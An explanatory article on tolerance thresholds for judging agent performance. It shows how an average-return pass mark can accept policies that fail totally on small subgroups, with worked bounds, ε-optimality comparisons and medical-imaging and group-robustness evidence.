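# Tolerance thresholds for acceptable agent performance, and how an average return can hide rare catastrophic failures

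## Policies, tasks and returns between 0 and 1

A tolerance threshold is a pass mark for an agent, which may be a computer program, a person or an animal. An evaluator sets the agent many problems of one kind, scores each attempt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and accepts the agent if its average score is at least 1 − ε. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), is how far the average may fall short of 1. A tolerance of 0.02 gives a pass mark of 0.98.

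José Hernández-Orallo gave this definition in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) and restated it in *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), where he also warned that an agent can do very badly on a few problems and still pass if it does well on many others. This hardly matters for a set of letter puzzles, but it matters a great deal for an agent that drives a car, because the harm from one failure can outweigh the benefit of a thousand successes.

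The definition grew out of an attempt to test humans, animals and machines on the same footing. *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda, 2012) proposed a discipline for this, called universal psychometrics after the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Tests made for people transfer badly to other subjects. A dolphin cannot read the instructions, and a machine can do well for the wrong reasons. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 over a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average, although its makers insisted that it was not intelligent. The C-test, an earlier attempt to derive test questions from the theory of computation, had subjects continue letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), so every answer was either right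 or wrong. Games, mazes and other tasks with graded scores also need a threshold for success, which Hernández-Orallo sets with the tolerance.

### Tasks, instances and attempts

Experimenters repeatedly showed Talon, a dolphin in the Florida Keys, two different quantities, such as a board with five dots and a board with three, and rewarded the dolphin for choosing the smaller. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, describes a computer version. Each board has sixteen cells, and a generator randomly picks how many hold a dot and how large each dot is. The sizes vary so that an agent cannot always win by choosing the lighter board. The agent answers "left" or "right" and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

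A *task*, written μ (mu), is a random source of problems of one kind, here the generator of pairs of boards. An *instance* is one particular problem from that source, such as five dots against three, with every dot in a fixed position. Formally, an instance is the task with all its random choices fixed in advance. A *policy*, written π (pi), is the rule or program an agent uses to choose its actions. An *attempt* is one try by the agent at one instance (Hernández-Orallo calls it a trial or an episode), and the *return*, written R, is the score of that attempt.

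The return is a score for the whole attempt. Researchers who train agents by reward often define it as the sum of the rewards the agent collects along the way, but Hernández-Orallo does not require this. To show why, he gives the example of a maze in which one agent may walk straight to the exit without needing any reward, while a slower one may receive many rewards and never get out.

A single return is weak evidence about a policy, because the task picks its instances by chance and many agents also act partly by chance. The *expected return* is the mean over both:

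E[R(π, μ)] = Σ p(σ) · E[R(π, μ^σ)]

Here μ^σ is one instance and p(σ) is the probability that the task produces it. The formula weights the agent's average return on each instance by that probability and adds up the results.

On the dot task, a program that recognises the dots and counts them can be right every time. Hernández-Orallo also tried programs that never count. They pick random points on each board, note how many land on black, and choose the board with fewer hits. With 100 points per board, such a program has an expected return of 0.8675. The expected return falls to 0.8495 with 50 points, 0.746 with 10, and 0.575 with a single point, which is still better than chance. Many studies of this task treat 80% correct as success, which amounts to a tolerance of 0.2. By that standard the program with 10 points fails, but those with 50 and 100 points pass, so passing doesn't show that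 a program can count.

An animal remembers and learns from earlier attempts, so its policy may change between the first attempt and the fiftieth. Hernández-Orallo's full notation therefore records how many attempts the agent makes in a row. The arithmetic is simpler for an agent that starts every attempt afresh, such as a program that its operator resets each time.

### Putting results on one scale

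Right and wrong answers turn into 1 and 0 directly. Points and times need a conversion, and the simplest one is a straight line between two chosen results:

R = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose an evaluator scoring games of Pac-Man takes 0 points as the worst result and 10,000 as the best. A game of 6,500 points has a return of 0.65. The same formula works for times, where lower is better. If 60 seconds is the worst time and 10 seconds the best, a run of 20 seconds has a return of 0.8. Results beyond either end count as 0 or 1.

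The evaluator chooses which results count as 0 and 1, and the meaning of the pass mark depends on that choice. If the evaluator of Pac-Man sets the best result at 20,000 points, the game that earned 0.65 now earns 0.325. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore means little unless the reader knows what 0 and 1 represent for that task.

Hernández-Orallo concludes that the exact value of ε is not very important, because one can always transform the returns and move the threshold with them. One could even use a fixed threshold of 0.5 for everything. This is safe for linear transformations, which change every policy's average in the same way, but it can fail for nonlinear ones applied to each return before averaging. For example, suppose one policy always scores 0.6 and another scores 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 accepts only the steady policy.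 Squaring every return keeps the individual results in the same order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but it lowers the returns between them. The averages become 0.36 and 0.5, and no threshold on the new scale accepts the steady policy and rejects the erratic one.

If one task yields between 0 and 1 point and another between 0 and 10,000, the second largely determines the average. Hernández-Orallo allows that this can be legitimate when both scores are in the same unit, such as euros, but they usually are not. Converting both to the range from 0 to 1 reduces the distortion but may not remove it. If every agent's return lies between 0 and 0.1 on one task and between 0.5 and 1 on the other (the ranges are his), replacing the worst agent with the best raises the two-task average by 0.05 through the first task and by 0.25 through the second. The second task then has an unintended weight five times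 that of the first.

Hernández-Orallo gives this reason for using a threshold. The evaluator sets a tolerance ε for each task, checks whether the agent's expected return reaches 1 − ε, and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With the ranges above, the pass mark might be 0.08 on the first task and 0.9 on the second. Passes on the two tasks are then comparable, so the evaluator can add them up.

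The threshold makes a narrow pass indistinguishable from a perfect record. The comparison also still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the tolerances. Hernández-Orallo points out that if the tolerances make one task much easier than the other, the easy one will dominate the combined result, so he wants tolerances that make the tasks similarly difficult. An alternative would be to grade each policy by its rank in a population of policies, but for machines there is no obvious population.

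He also uses the threshold to measure a task's difficulty, as the computational effort of finding a policy that meets it. Pac-Man, for example, has no definite difficulty until one specifies how many points the player must reach.

### Two sources of spread

An agent's returns vary within a single task because some instances suit it better than others and because it may do better or worse when it tries the same instance again.

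Two useless policies for the dot task can have the same expected return but fail in different ways. One always answers "left", and the other tosses a coin. If the correct board is on the left half of the time, both have an expected return of 0.5, and their records after a hundred different pairs of boards look much alike. But the first policy gets the same pairs wrong every time, so all the variation in its returns comes from differences between instances. The coin tosser has an even chance on every pair, so all the variation in its returns comes from chance, which shows up between repeated attempts at the same instance. One attempt per instance can't distinguish the two policies, but repeating a few instances quickly does.

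Most agents show both kinds. The point-throwing programs give inconsistent answers when the black areas on the two boards are nearly equal. They also usually choose wrongly, however often they try, when the darker board has a few large dots and the other has many small ones.

The variance of the return (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the variance of the instance averages plus the average variance within an instance. The variance of the return is 0.25 for both guessing policies, but all of it comes from the first term for the policy that always answers "left" and from the second term for the coin tosser.

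This affects how an evaluator should use a limited number of attempts. Hernández-Orallo criticises the common machine learning habit of running a system ten times on each of 20 problems. Running it once on each of 200 problems takes the same number of attempts and gives more information. He suspects the habit persists partly because repeating a run is less work than preparing another problem.

A short calculation supports him. With n randomly chosen instances and m attempts at each, the variance of the measured average is

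(variance between instances) / n + (variance within instances) / (n × m)

For the policy that always answers "left", the measured average has a typical error of about 0.11 with 20 instances and ten attempts each, and about 0.035 with 200 instances and one attempt each. For the coin tosser, the error is about 0.035 under both plans. Fresh instances are therefore never worse than repetitions for estimating an average, and are often much better. Repetitions are worth running when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent is reliable on a given problem, which the average does not show.

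### Three agents with the same average

The expected return reduces all of this variation to one number, so very different records can have the same expected return. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, which has the same expected return as a policy that returns 0.5 every time. He uses it to argue that erratic results make a policy harder to verify. The same observation affects how much we can conclude from a pass.

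In this example, three agents, A, B and C, attempt one task with a tolerance of 0.02, so the pass mark is 0.98. Each agent starts every attempt afresh and always gets the same return on the same instance, so its returns vary only between instances.

| Agent | Return on each instance | Expected return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 on all instances | 0.98 | pass |
| B | 1 on 98% of instances, 0 on the other 2% | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98 | pass |
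| C | 1 on half of the instances, 0.96 on the other half | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.98 | pass |

Over 1,000 typical instances, each agent falls 20 points short of a perfect 1,000. Agent A loses 0.02 on every instance. Agent C loses 0.04 on 500 instances and nothing on the rest. Agent B loses nothing on 980 instances and the full point on the other 20. If the task were delivering parcels, A and C would deliver every parcel on time or slightly late, while B would lose one parcel in fifty.

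The threshold does not distinguish between the three. Should it, and if so, what would an evaluator have to measure to tell B from the other two?

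## The set of acceptable policies at a given tolerance

Agents A, B and C pass together because the verdict depends on one number per policy. Many other policies pass with them. Hernández-Orallo collects all of these in the *acceptable set* of a task μ:

A(μ) = {π : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε}

The acceptable set contains every policy π whose expected return on μ is at least 1 − ε. He writes the expected return as a double-struck R. The longer form E[R] distinguishes it from the return of one attempt.

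His full notation labels the set with the tolerance ε and the number of consecutive attempts, ν (nu), because both affect which policies belong. The expected return is then the average per attempt, not the sum. Each task also has a time limit per attempt, τ (tau), so a slow policy that is acceptable under a long limit can be unacceptable under a short one.

The number of attempts matters for agents that learn. In one of his example tasks, the agent must output the same long text every time, and it sees the correct text after each attempt. A short program can copy what it saw last time. Suppose it scores 0 on the first attempt and 1 on all later ones, so its average over ν attempts is (ν − 1)/ν. With a tolerance of 0.02, this program is unacceptable over 10 attempts, because it averages only 0.9, but acceptable over 50 or more. For agents that start every attempt afresh, as A, B and C do,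 ν makes no difference.

In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo wrote the same definition as a function that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and called a passing policy *ε-acceptable*. The text beside one graph misprints the tolerance as ε = 0.9. The graph's pass mark is 0.9, and its caption correctly has 0.9 = 1 − ε, so the tolerance is 0.1. A tolerance of 0.9 would accept any policy with an expected return of 0.1. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), the published version of the note, repeats the error.

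Raising the tolerance ε can add policies to the set but never removes one. For example, a policy that is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.02 has an expected return of at least 0.98, which also meets the minimum of 0.9 at a tolerance of 0.1. At ε = 1 every policy is acceptable. At ε = 0 the expected return must be exactly 1, and since no single return can exceed 1, the policy must score 1 on every instance with nonzero probability. Any tolerance above 0 allows an occasional terrible result.

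### The dot task at several tolerances

The dot task gives a numerical example of this growth. The table covers the counting program, the four point-throwing programs and the policy that always answers "left".

| Tolerance | Pass mark | Acceptable policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | counting |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | counting; 100 points (0.8675) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | the same, and 50 points (0.8495) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | no change |
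| 0.3 | 0.7 | the same, and 10 points (0.746) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | all six, including 1 point (0.575) and "always left" (0.5) |

Some animal studies set the mark at 75% instead of 80%. *Application of an abstract concept across magnitude dimensions by fish* describes training ten fish to choose the smaller of two quantities, 10 and 20. A fish moved on to the test phase once it had chosen correctly on 75% of trials (9 out of 12) over two consecutive days. *Trained Quantity Abilities in Horses (Equus caballus)* uses the same criterion for a horse called Shanty, who had to choose the larger of two sets of dots, and describes it as common in training studies of mammals. At the 75% mark, the program with 10 points would still fail the computer version of the task, by 0.004.

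The horse experimenters justify their mark by noting that 75% correct over two days is a statistically significant preference, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. A tolerance serves a different purpose, because it measures how far a policy falls short of perfection rather than how far it is from chance. On a task with two choices, guessing earns 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.2 covers two fifths of the distance between guessing and a perfect record.

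The same experiment shows how an average can hide a weakness in one kind of instance. To stop Shanty from judging by the total area of the dots, the experimenters made that area equal on both sides in a third of the trials. They controlled it partly in another third and not at all in the rest. Suppose a policy chooses only by area, chooses at random when the areas are equal, and is correct on all the other trials. Its expected return is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, which is above both the 75% and the 80% mark. An evaluator would need a separate score for the equal-area trials to notice that this policy doesn't use the number of dots.

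### Difficulty as the cheapest acceptable policy

Hernández-Orallo needed the acceptable set mainly to define difficulty as the effort of finding a policy that passes. He considered doing without a threshold and defining difficulty as the lowest ratio of a policy's length to its expected return. The length, L(π), is the number of bits in the policy's program. In his illustration, a one-bit policy with an expected return of 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, and the best two-bit policy, with an expected return of 0.78, has a ratio of 2.56. Programs of three bits or more have a ratio of at least 3 even if they are perfect, so the poor one-bit policy sets the difficulty. He objected that there is no clear reason why doubling the return should justify doubling the length, and that any other formula for the trade-off would be rather arbitrary.

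He had also tried the opposite extreme, which was to take the shortest policy that achieves the best possible expected return. That best value may be hard to calculate. Besides, a very good agent with one minor inefficiency would not count as having solved the task, so the difficulty would describe only the perfect policy. A tolerance avoids both problems. The difficulty becomes the length of the shortest acceptable policy:

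K(μ) = min L(π), over all π in A(μ)

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Here the program has to perform a task acceptably instead of printing a string.

A policy 80 bits long fails every task with a difficulty above 80, because passing a task would mean its difficulty was at most 80. Without the threshold, a very simple policy could get partial credit on tasks of any difficulty. If no policy is acceptable for a task, its difficulty is infinite.

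Length alone ignores running time. A point-throwing program hardly becomes longer when its author replaces 50 points with a million, but it becomes much slower. Hernández-Orallo therefore gives a second measure, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps S that the policy takes on an average attempt:

Kt(μ) = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)], over all π in A(μ)

The logarithm comes from the cost of a blind search. There are roughly 2^L programs to try before one reaches a program of length L, and running each for S steps takes about 2^L × S steps in total. The binary logarithm of this product is L + log₂ S. One extra bit of program therefore costs as much as doubling the running time. (In a later refinement he adds a term for the attempts it takes to verify that a policy passes.)

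These invented figures show how the tolerance affects difficulty. Suppose a counting program has 300 bits and takes 1,000 steps, while a program that throws 50 points has 60 bits and takes 2,000 steps. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the steps to the number of bits gives about 310 for the first and 71 for the second. At a tolerance of 0.2 both are acceptable, so the difficulty is at most 71. At a tolerance of 0.1, if no number of points can raise a program's expected return to 0.9, only the counting program is acceptable and the difficulty rises to 310. At 0.5, "always left" is acceptable and the difficulty is close to zero.

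The acceptable policy that needs the least computation also tends to pass narrowly. On the dot task with an 80% mark, the point-thrower that needs the least computation uses between 10 and 50 points, just enough to reach 0.8, because further accuracy takes extra steps and doesn't affect whether the policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo describes a similar effect when an evaluator mixes an easy task and a hard one in equal parts. A policy might score 0.8 on the easy half and only 0.4 on the hard half. Its average of 0.6 may be acceptable at a moderate tolerance, and a search that uses little computation will find this policy before one that does both halves well.

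He uses this to measure the difficulty of a single instance. He starts with a high tolerance and finds the acceptable policy that needs the fewest resources, then lowers the tolerance step by step and notes how that policy changes. The difficulty of an instance is the amount of resources needed by the first policy in this series that handles it acceptably. If an instance's solution has nothing in common with the others, the series won't handle it until the tolerance is very low. An instance that comes up once in a thousand attempts can add at most 0.001 to the expected return, so code written only for that instance makes a program longer and almost never determines whether the program is acceptable. This is worrying if the rare instance is the dangerous one.

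### Tolerance on the mean and tolerance on each attempt

An evaluator could instead require every attempt to reach a minimum return. Hernández-Orallo stresses that this is not the same as a tolerance on the expected return. A policy that never falls below 0.98 also averages at least 0.98, but a policy with that average can still fall below 0.98 on some attempts, so the stricter rule accepts only part of the original set. Agent A returns 0.98 every time and passes both rules. Agent B, which fails totally on 2% of instances, and agent C, which alternates between 1 and 0.96, pass only the rule on the expected return.

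A softer version scores each attempt 1 if it reaches the floor and 0 if it doesn't, then sets a tolerance on the average score.

| Agent | Expected return | Attempts at 0.98 or above | Attempts at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.98 | 98% | 98% |
| C | 0.98 | 50% | 100% |

Which agents pass depends heavily on the floor. If the floor is 0.98 and 98% of attempts must reach it, A and B pass and C fails. In the parcel example, this means rejecting the agent that is sometimes slightly late and keeping the one that loses parcels. If the floor is 0.95 and 99% of attempts must reach it, A and C pass and B fails. So a tolerance on single attempts can separate B from the others, but the evaluator has to choose two numbers well instead of one. Hernández-Orallo put the tolerance on the mean because he wanted to allow agents whose results vary.

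### Distance from 1 and distance from the best achievable result

On some tasks no policy can reach an expected return of 1. If one attempt in ten fails by chance whatever the agent does, the best achievable expected return is 0.9, and the acceptable set is empty at any tolerance below 0.1. When verifying policies, Hernández-Orallo measures the tolerance from the best achievable value, which he calls r*, so the threshold becomes r* − ε. With r* = 0.9 and ε = 0.15, the threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.85 under the original definition.

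The two versions can give opposite results. He describes a task that yields 0 or 0.6 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Every policy has an expected return of 0.3, so r* is 0.3. Every policy is then acceptable even at ε = 0 if we measure the tolerance from r*, but none is acceptable until ε reaches 0.7 if we measure it from 1.

Distance from r* is a fair measure of how well the agent chose, since it excludes failures that no choice could have avoided. When deciding whether to use an agent at all, what usually matters is how good the results were, which is measured by distance from 1. If even the best available program for a medical procedure fails one patient in ten, a program within 0.01 of it is nearly as good as possible but may still be too dangerous to use.

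Using r* in practice also requires knowing its value. When the true value is unknown, Hernández-Orallo suggests assuming r* = 1, which brings back the original definition. He notes that r* may not even exist, because there could be an endless series of programs, each a little slower and a little better than the one before. Overestimating r* can also put the pass mark out of reach, in which case a search for an acceptable policy never ends.

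### ε-acceptable and ε-optimal policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a similar-sounding term, the *ε-optimal policy*. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action at each step, and its current state and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. The *value* of a policy in a state is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

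*Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) defines a policy as ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value from every starting state. Unlike ε-acceptability, this definition measures the shortfall from the best achievable value, as r* does, and requires the policy to be good enough in each state rather than only on average.

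The second difference matters a lot for agents like B. The table gives the smallest tolerance at which each agent is acceptable, assuming that each instance is a starting state and that some policy scores 1 on all of them.

| Agent | ε-acceptable from | ε-optimal in every state from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 |

B loses everything in some states, so it is ε-optimal only at a tolerance so large that every policy qualifies. The stricter definition therefore detects failures confined to particular instances, but it still averages over chance within a state, so it misses rare failures that can occur in any instance. For example, an agent that fails totally, at random, in 2% of its attempts at every instance loses as many parcels as B in the long run. Its value is still 0.98 in every state, so it is ε-optimal at a tolerance of 0.02.

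A good value at the start also does not guarantee good values later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines ε-optimality over histories, which are complete records of what the agent has done and observed. A policy that is exactly optimal at the start takes optimal actions in every history it can reach, but a policy that is only ε-optimal at the start may fall more than ε behind later. For example, suppose a policy always loses from a winnable position that arises in one game out of a hundred. The policy is within 0.01 of the best before the game begins, but a full point behind once that position arises.

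Some definitions require near-optimality only for a given distribution of starting states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a policy ε-optimal if it is within ε of the best for one such distribution, and *uniformly* ε-optimal if this holds for every distribution. A policy that is optimal for one distribution may act badly in states it never reaches from those starting states. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a fixed distribution of starting states, and requires a learning algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best with a stated probability.

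This weaker form is close to Hernández-Orallo's definition, and the two are the same on the dot task. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that supervised learning, in which a program learns to give correct answers from examples, is a simple case of reinforcement learning with one step, two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. The dot task has this form. A counting program can be right every time, so the best achievable expected return is 1, and a policy is ε-acceptable whenever its expected return is within ε of that.

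The argument for the weaker form is that the stronger one can be impossible to meet. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is too strict to expect near-optimal value at every history from an agent that has to learn how its environment works. Such an agent will make mistakes while it learns, so it may be reasonable to require only that it eventually behaves nearly optimally. This requirement is sensible for studying learning algorithms, but it offers less assurance when an early mistake could be irreversible.

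### Whether the value of ε matters

In his later paper, Hernández-Orallo states more exactly his claim that the value of ε is not very important. He says that after any monotonic transformation of the responses (one that keeps them in order), another ε gives the same acceptable set.

This is true if we transform the *expected* return. An increasing function f keeps the policies in order, so the policies with E[R] ≥ 1 − ε are the ones with f(E[R]) ≥ f(1 − ε), and the new tolerance is 1 − f(1 − ε). But it can fail, as it did for the steady and the erratic policy, when an evaluator transforms the return of each attempt and takes the average afterwards. Squares and square roots, for example, separate agents A, B and C, which had the same expected return:

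| Agent | Original returns | Squared returns | Square roots of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.9604 | 0.9899 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.9608 | 0.9899 |

B's returns are all 0 or 1, so squaring them or taking their square roots leaves its average unchanged. Squaring nearly doubles A's shortfall, from 0.02 to 0.0396, and only B still meets the pass mark of 0.98. Taking square roots instead roughly halves A's shortfall, and a pass mark of 0.985 then accepts A and C but rejects B. On the original scale, every tolerance accepts either all three policies or none.

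No choice of ε restores the original set after squaring. For A to pass, the pass mark must be at most 0.9604. Suppose an agent D succeeds fully on 97% of instances and fails totally on the rest. Its expected return is 0.97 on both scales, so it fails the original pass mark of 0.98 but passes any mark on the squared scale that is low enough for A. Square roots cause a similar problem. For B to pass, the mark must be at most 0.98, but then an agent that returns 0.97 every time also passes, because the square root of 0.97 is about 0.985.

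The claim holds for linear transformations. It also holds for any increasing transformation on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as the C-test and the dot task, because there are only two scores to change and a linear transformation can change them in the same way. On tasks with partial scores, such as Pac-Man or parcel delivery, the scores given to middling results affect which policies are acceptable, and adjusting ε afterwards cannot in general reverse that effect.

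## How badly a policy can fail and still pass

In 2015 Hernández-Orallo remarked that, under any tolerance above 0, an agent may go "terribly wrong in a few instances" and still be acceptable. A short derivation from his definition shows how often and how badly such an agent can fail.

Call 1 − R the *loss* of an attempt. It is 0 for a perfect attempt and 1 for a total failure, meaning an attempt with a return of 0. A policy passes if E[R] ≥ 1 − ε, which is the same condition as

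E[1 − R] ≤ ε

The tolerance is therefore a limit on the average loss.

### How many attempts can go wrong

Suppose a share s of attempts each lose at least t. Those attempts alone add at least s × t to the average loss, and no other attempt can offset this, because a loss is never negative. So s × t is at most ε, which gives

share of attempts losing at least t ≤ ε / t

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. At a tolerance of 0.02 it gives these limits:

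| Loss per attempt | Largest possible share of attempts | Agent that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total failure) | 2% | B |
| at least 0.5 | 4% | |
| at least 0.1 | 20% | |
| at least 0.04 | 50% | C |
| at least 0.02 | 100% | A |

Each of the three agents from the earlier example reaches the limit at a different loss. No policy can reach all the limits at once. B's total failures use up its whole allowance, so it has to be perfect the rest of the time.

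By the same formula, an evaluator who relies on the average alone needs ε = 0.0001, or a pass mark of 0.9999, to limit total failures to one attempt in 10,000. On tasks with partial scores, that pass mark would also reject an agent that returns 0.999 every time, even though it never does anything worse than arrive slightly late.

### The worst result for a subgroup

The same reasoning applies to any subgroup of attempts, such as the parcels for one village. Let the subgroup make up a share q of all attempts and have a mean return of m. The remaining attempts average at most 1, so

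E[R] ≤ q × m + (1 − q)

A policy that passes has an expected return of at least 1 − ε. Combining the two gives q × m ≥ q − ε, and therefore

m ≥ 1 − ε / q

Since returns can't be negative, a pass guarantees the subgroup a mean of 1 − ε/q or 0, whichever is larger. At a tolerance of 0.02:

| Subgroup's share of attempts | Guaranteed mean return |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.8 |
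| 5% | 0.6 |
| 4% | 0.5 |
| 2% or less | 0 |

A policy can pass while failing every instance in a subgroup, as long as the subgroup's share of all instances is no larger than the tolerance. Agent B reaches this bound too. Its mean return is 0 on the 2% of instances it fails, and any larger subgroup that contains all of them has exactly the mean in the table. If one village receives 2% of the parcels and B loses those, B still passes even though nobody in the village ever gets a parcel.

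*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates this kind of worst case from data instead of bounding it. The worst case is the highest average loss among all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the cases, a tail average called the conditional value at risk. Evaluators who only check a short list of groups can miss the worst-off one, because it may depend on a combination of attributes. In the paper's example, the errors of a program that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, vary much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone.

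The suggested share for the warfarin data is 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. If an evaluator scored the doses from 0 to 1 and required only an average of at least 0.98, a group of that size could average as low as 0.6 and the policy would still pass.

Li and his co-authors also ask how small a subgroup can be before its average loss may become unacceptable. Someone who knows only that a policy passed can find this size by dividing the tolerance by the acceptable loss. With a tolerance of 0.02 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, every subgroup that makes up at least 20% of attempts is safe, but smaller ones may not be. Agent A is safe for subgroups of any size because it loses 0.02 everywhere, but you can't tell that from its average.

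### From shares to counts

If each attempt uses an independently drawn instance and has a 2% chance of total failure, the chance of no total failure in n attempts is 0.98ⁿ. At least one total failure is therefore more likely over a million attempts than over a hundred.

| Attempts | Expected total failures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
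| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | effectively zero |

An acceptable policy can therefore produce about 20,000 total failures in a million attempts, give or take a few hundred by chance. Even a run of 100 attempts has only about a 13% chance of containing none.

The number of customers affected by a given loss rate depends on whether the losses are independent. Suppose each of B's customers orders 100 parcels to the same address, and B either always or never finds a given address. Then 98% of customers receive everything and 2% receive nothing. An agent that lost 2% of parcels at random would leave about 87% of customers missing at least one.

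### Which instances a cheap policy gives up

The bounds limit how much a policy can fail but leave open where. Hernández-Orallo offers a way to think about this with task mixtures. He writes

αμ₁ ⊕ (1 − α)μ₂

for a task made from two others. Before each attempt a biased coin picks μ₁ with probability α and μ₂ otherwise. For an agent that starts every attempt afresh, the expected return on the mixture is α times its expected return on μ₁ plus (1 − α) times its expected return on μ₂. The task μ₂ is then simply a subgroup with share 1 − α.

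One can also split an existing task, as Hernández-Orallo does with addition, separating sums of the form 0 + x from all others. The sums with a zero are trivial on their own, but removing them doesn't make the rest easier, and a program that can do the rest can also do them. The split matters for a tolerance when the smaller part needs code that the larger part never uses.

In a hypothetical delivery task, 98% of parcels go to routine addresses and 2% go to islands that need a ferry. A 100-bit policy delivers every routine parcel but loses every island parcel, while a 400-bit policy delivers everything. No policy shorter than 100 bits delivers anything, and none shorter than 400 bits delivers more than 98% of the parcels. All the policies have the same running time, so only length matters.

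| Policy | Routine addresses | Island addresses | Expected return | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | pass | fail |
| 400 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |

The difficulty of the task is the length of its shortest acceptable policy, which is 100 bits at a tolerance of 0.02 and 400 bits at 0.01. At the looser tolerance, a blind search that tries short programs first and stops at the first acceptable one will always stop at the policy that loses the island parcels. It would have to try roughly 2³⁰⁰ times as many programs to reach the 400-bit policy.

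The difficulty of a single instance follows the same logic. Let Opt(μ) contain the cheapest acceptable policy for the whole task at every tolerance from 0 to 1. Hernández-Orallo then defines the difficulty of an instance μ^σ as

ħ(μ^σ | μ) = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)], over all π in Opt(μ) that are acceptable on μ^σ

where L is the policy's length and S the number of steps it takes. With running time left out, a routine address has a difficulty of 100 bits and an island address 400.

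This holds even if a program that delivers only to islands would be much shorter, say 150 bits. That program averages 0.02 on the whole task. At any tolerance loose enough to make it acceptable, the 100-bit policy is also acceptable and is shorter, so the island program is never in Opt(μ). Hernández-Orallo describes difficulty in this sense as "rareness", which is separate from how hard the instance would be in isolation.

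Whether the short policy passes depends on the share of island addresses in the task. If they made up 3%, the policy would average 0.97 and fail at a tolerance of 0.02. An evaluator who cares about the islands can therefore test both kinds of address equally often. The short policy then scores 0.5, and any policy that passes at 0.02 must average at least 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.96 on island addresses. This test no longer measures the average in normal service, but the evaluator can recover it by weighting the island result by 0.02 and the other result by 0.98. The evaluator must know in advance which instances are unusual.

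### Do trained systems fail this way?

All of this shows only what the rule permits, not what real systems do. Nobody trains a neural network by listing programs from short to long. A large network may have enough capacity to store the island addresses, and its losses could be spread evenly, like those of agent A. Whether good averages hide bad subgroups in practice is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from medical imaging.

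In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by type. The program found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the cases and about a third of the roughly 12 misses. If all the misses had been subtle fractures, the program would have found only 68% of that group with the same overall detection rate.

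Their example of collapsed lungs is more worrying. They measured the probability that a program ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. This probability was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the program did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Untreated patients accounted for only a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test.

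However, rarity alone did not predict failure. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, only 11% of images showed metal hardware, which is easy to see, and a program recognised these as abnormal more reliably than abnormal images in general. This agrees with Hernández-Orallo's definition, in which a rare instance is difficult only if the policy that handles the common ones doesn't also work for it.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares average accuracy with accuracy on the worst of several predefined groups, which are built around misleading clues. For example, waterbirds in its bird photographs usually appear against water, so a network can classify most of the photographs correctly by looking at the background but fail on a waterbird over land.

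| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 56 of 4,795 |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 82.5% | 65.7% | 1,521 of 206,175 |

These networks classified at least 99.9% of their training examples correctly even in the worst group, so the objection is partly right: they had enough capacity to fit the rare cases. However, they memorised those cases without learning anything that worked on new ones. The cause is different in the delivery example, but the evaluator faces the same problem of a high average with a poor result for one group.

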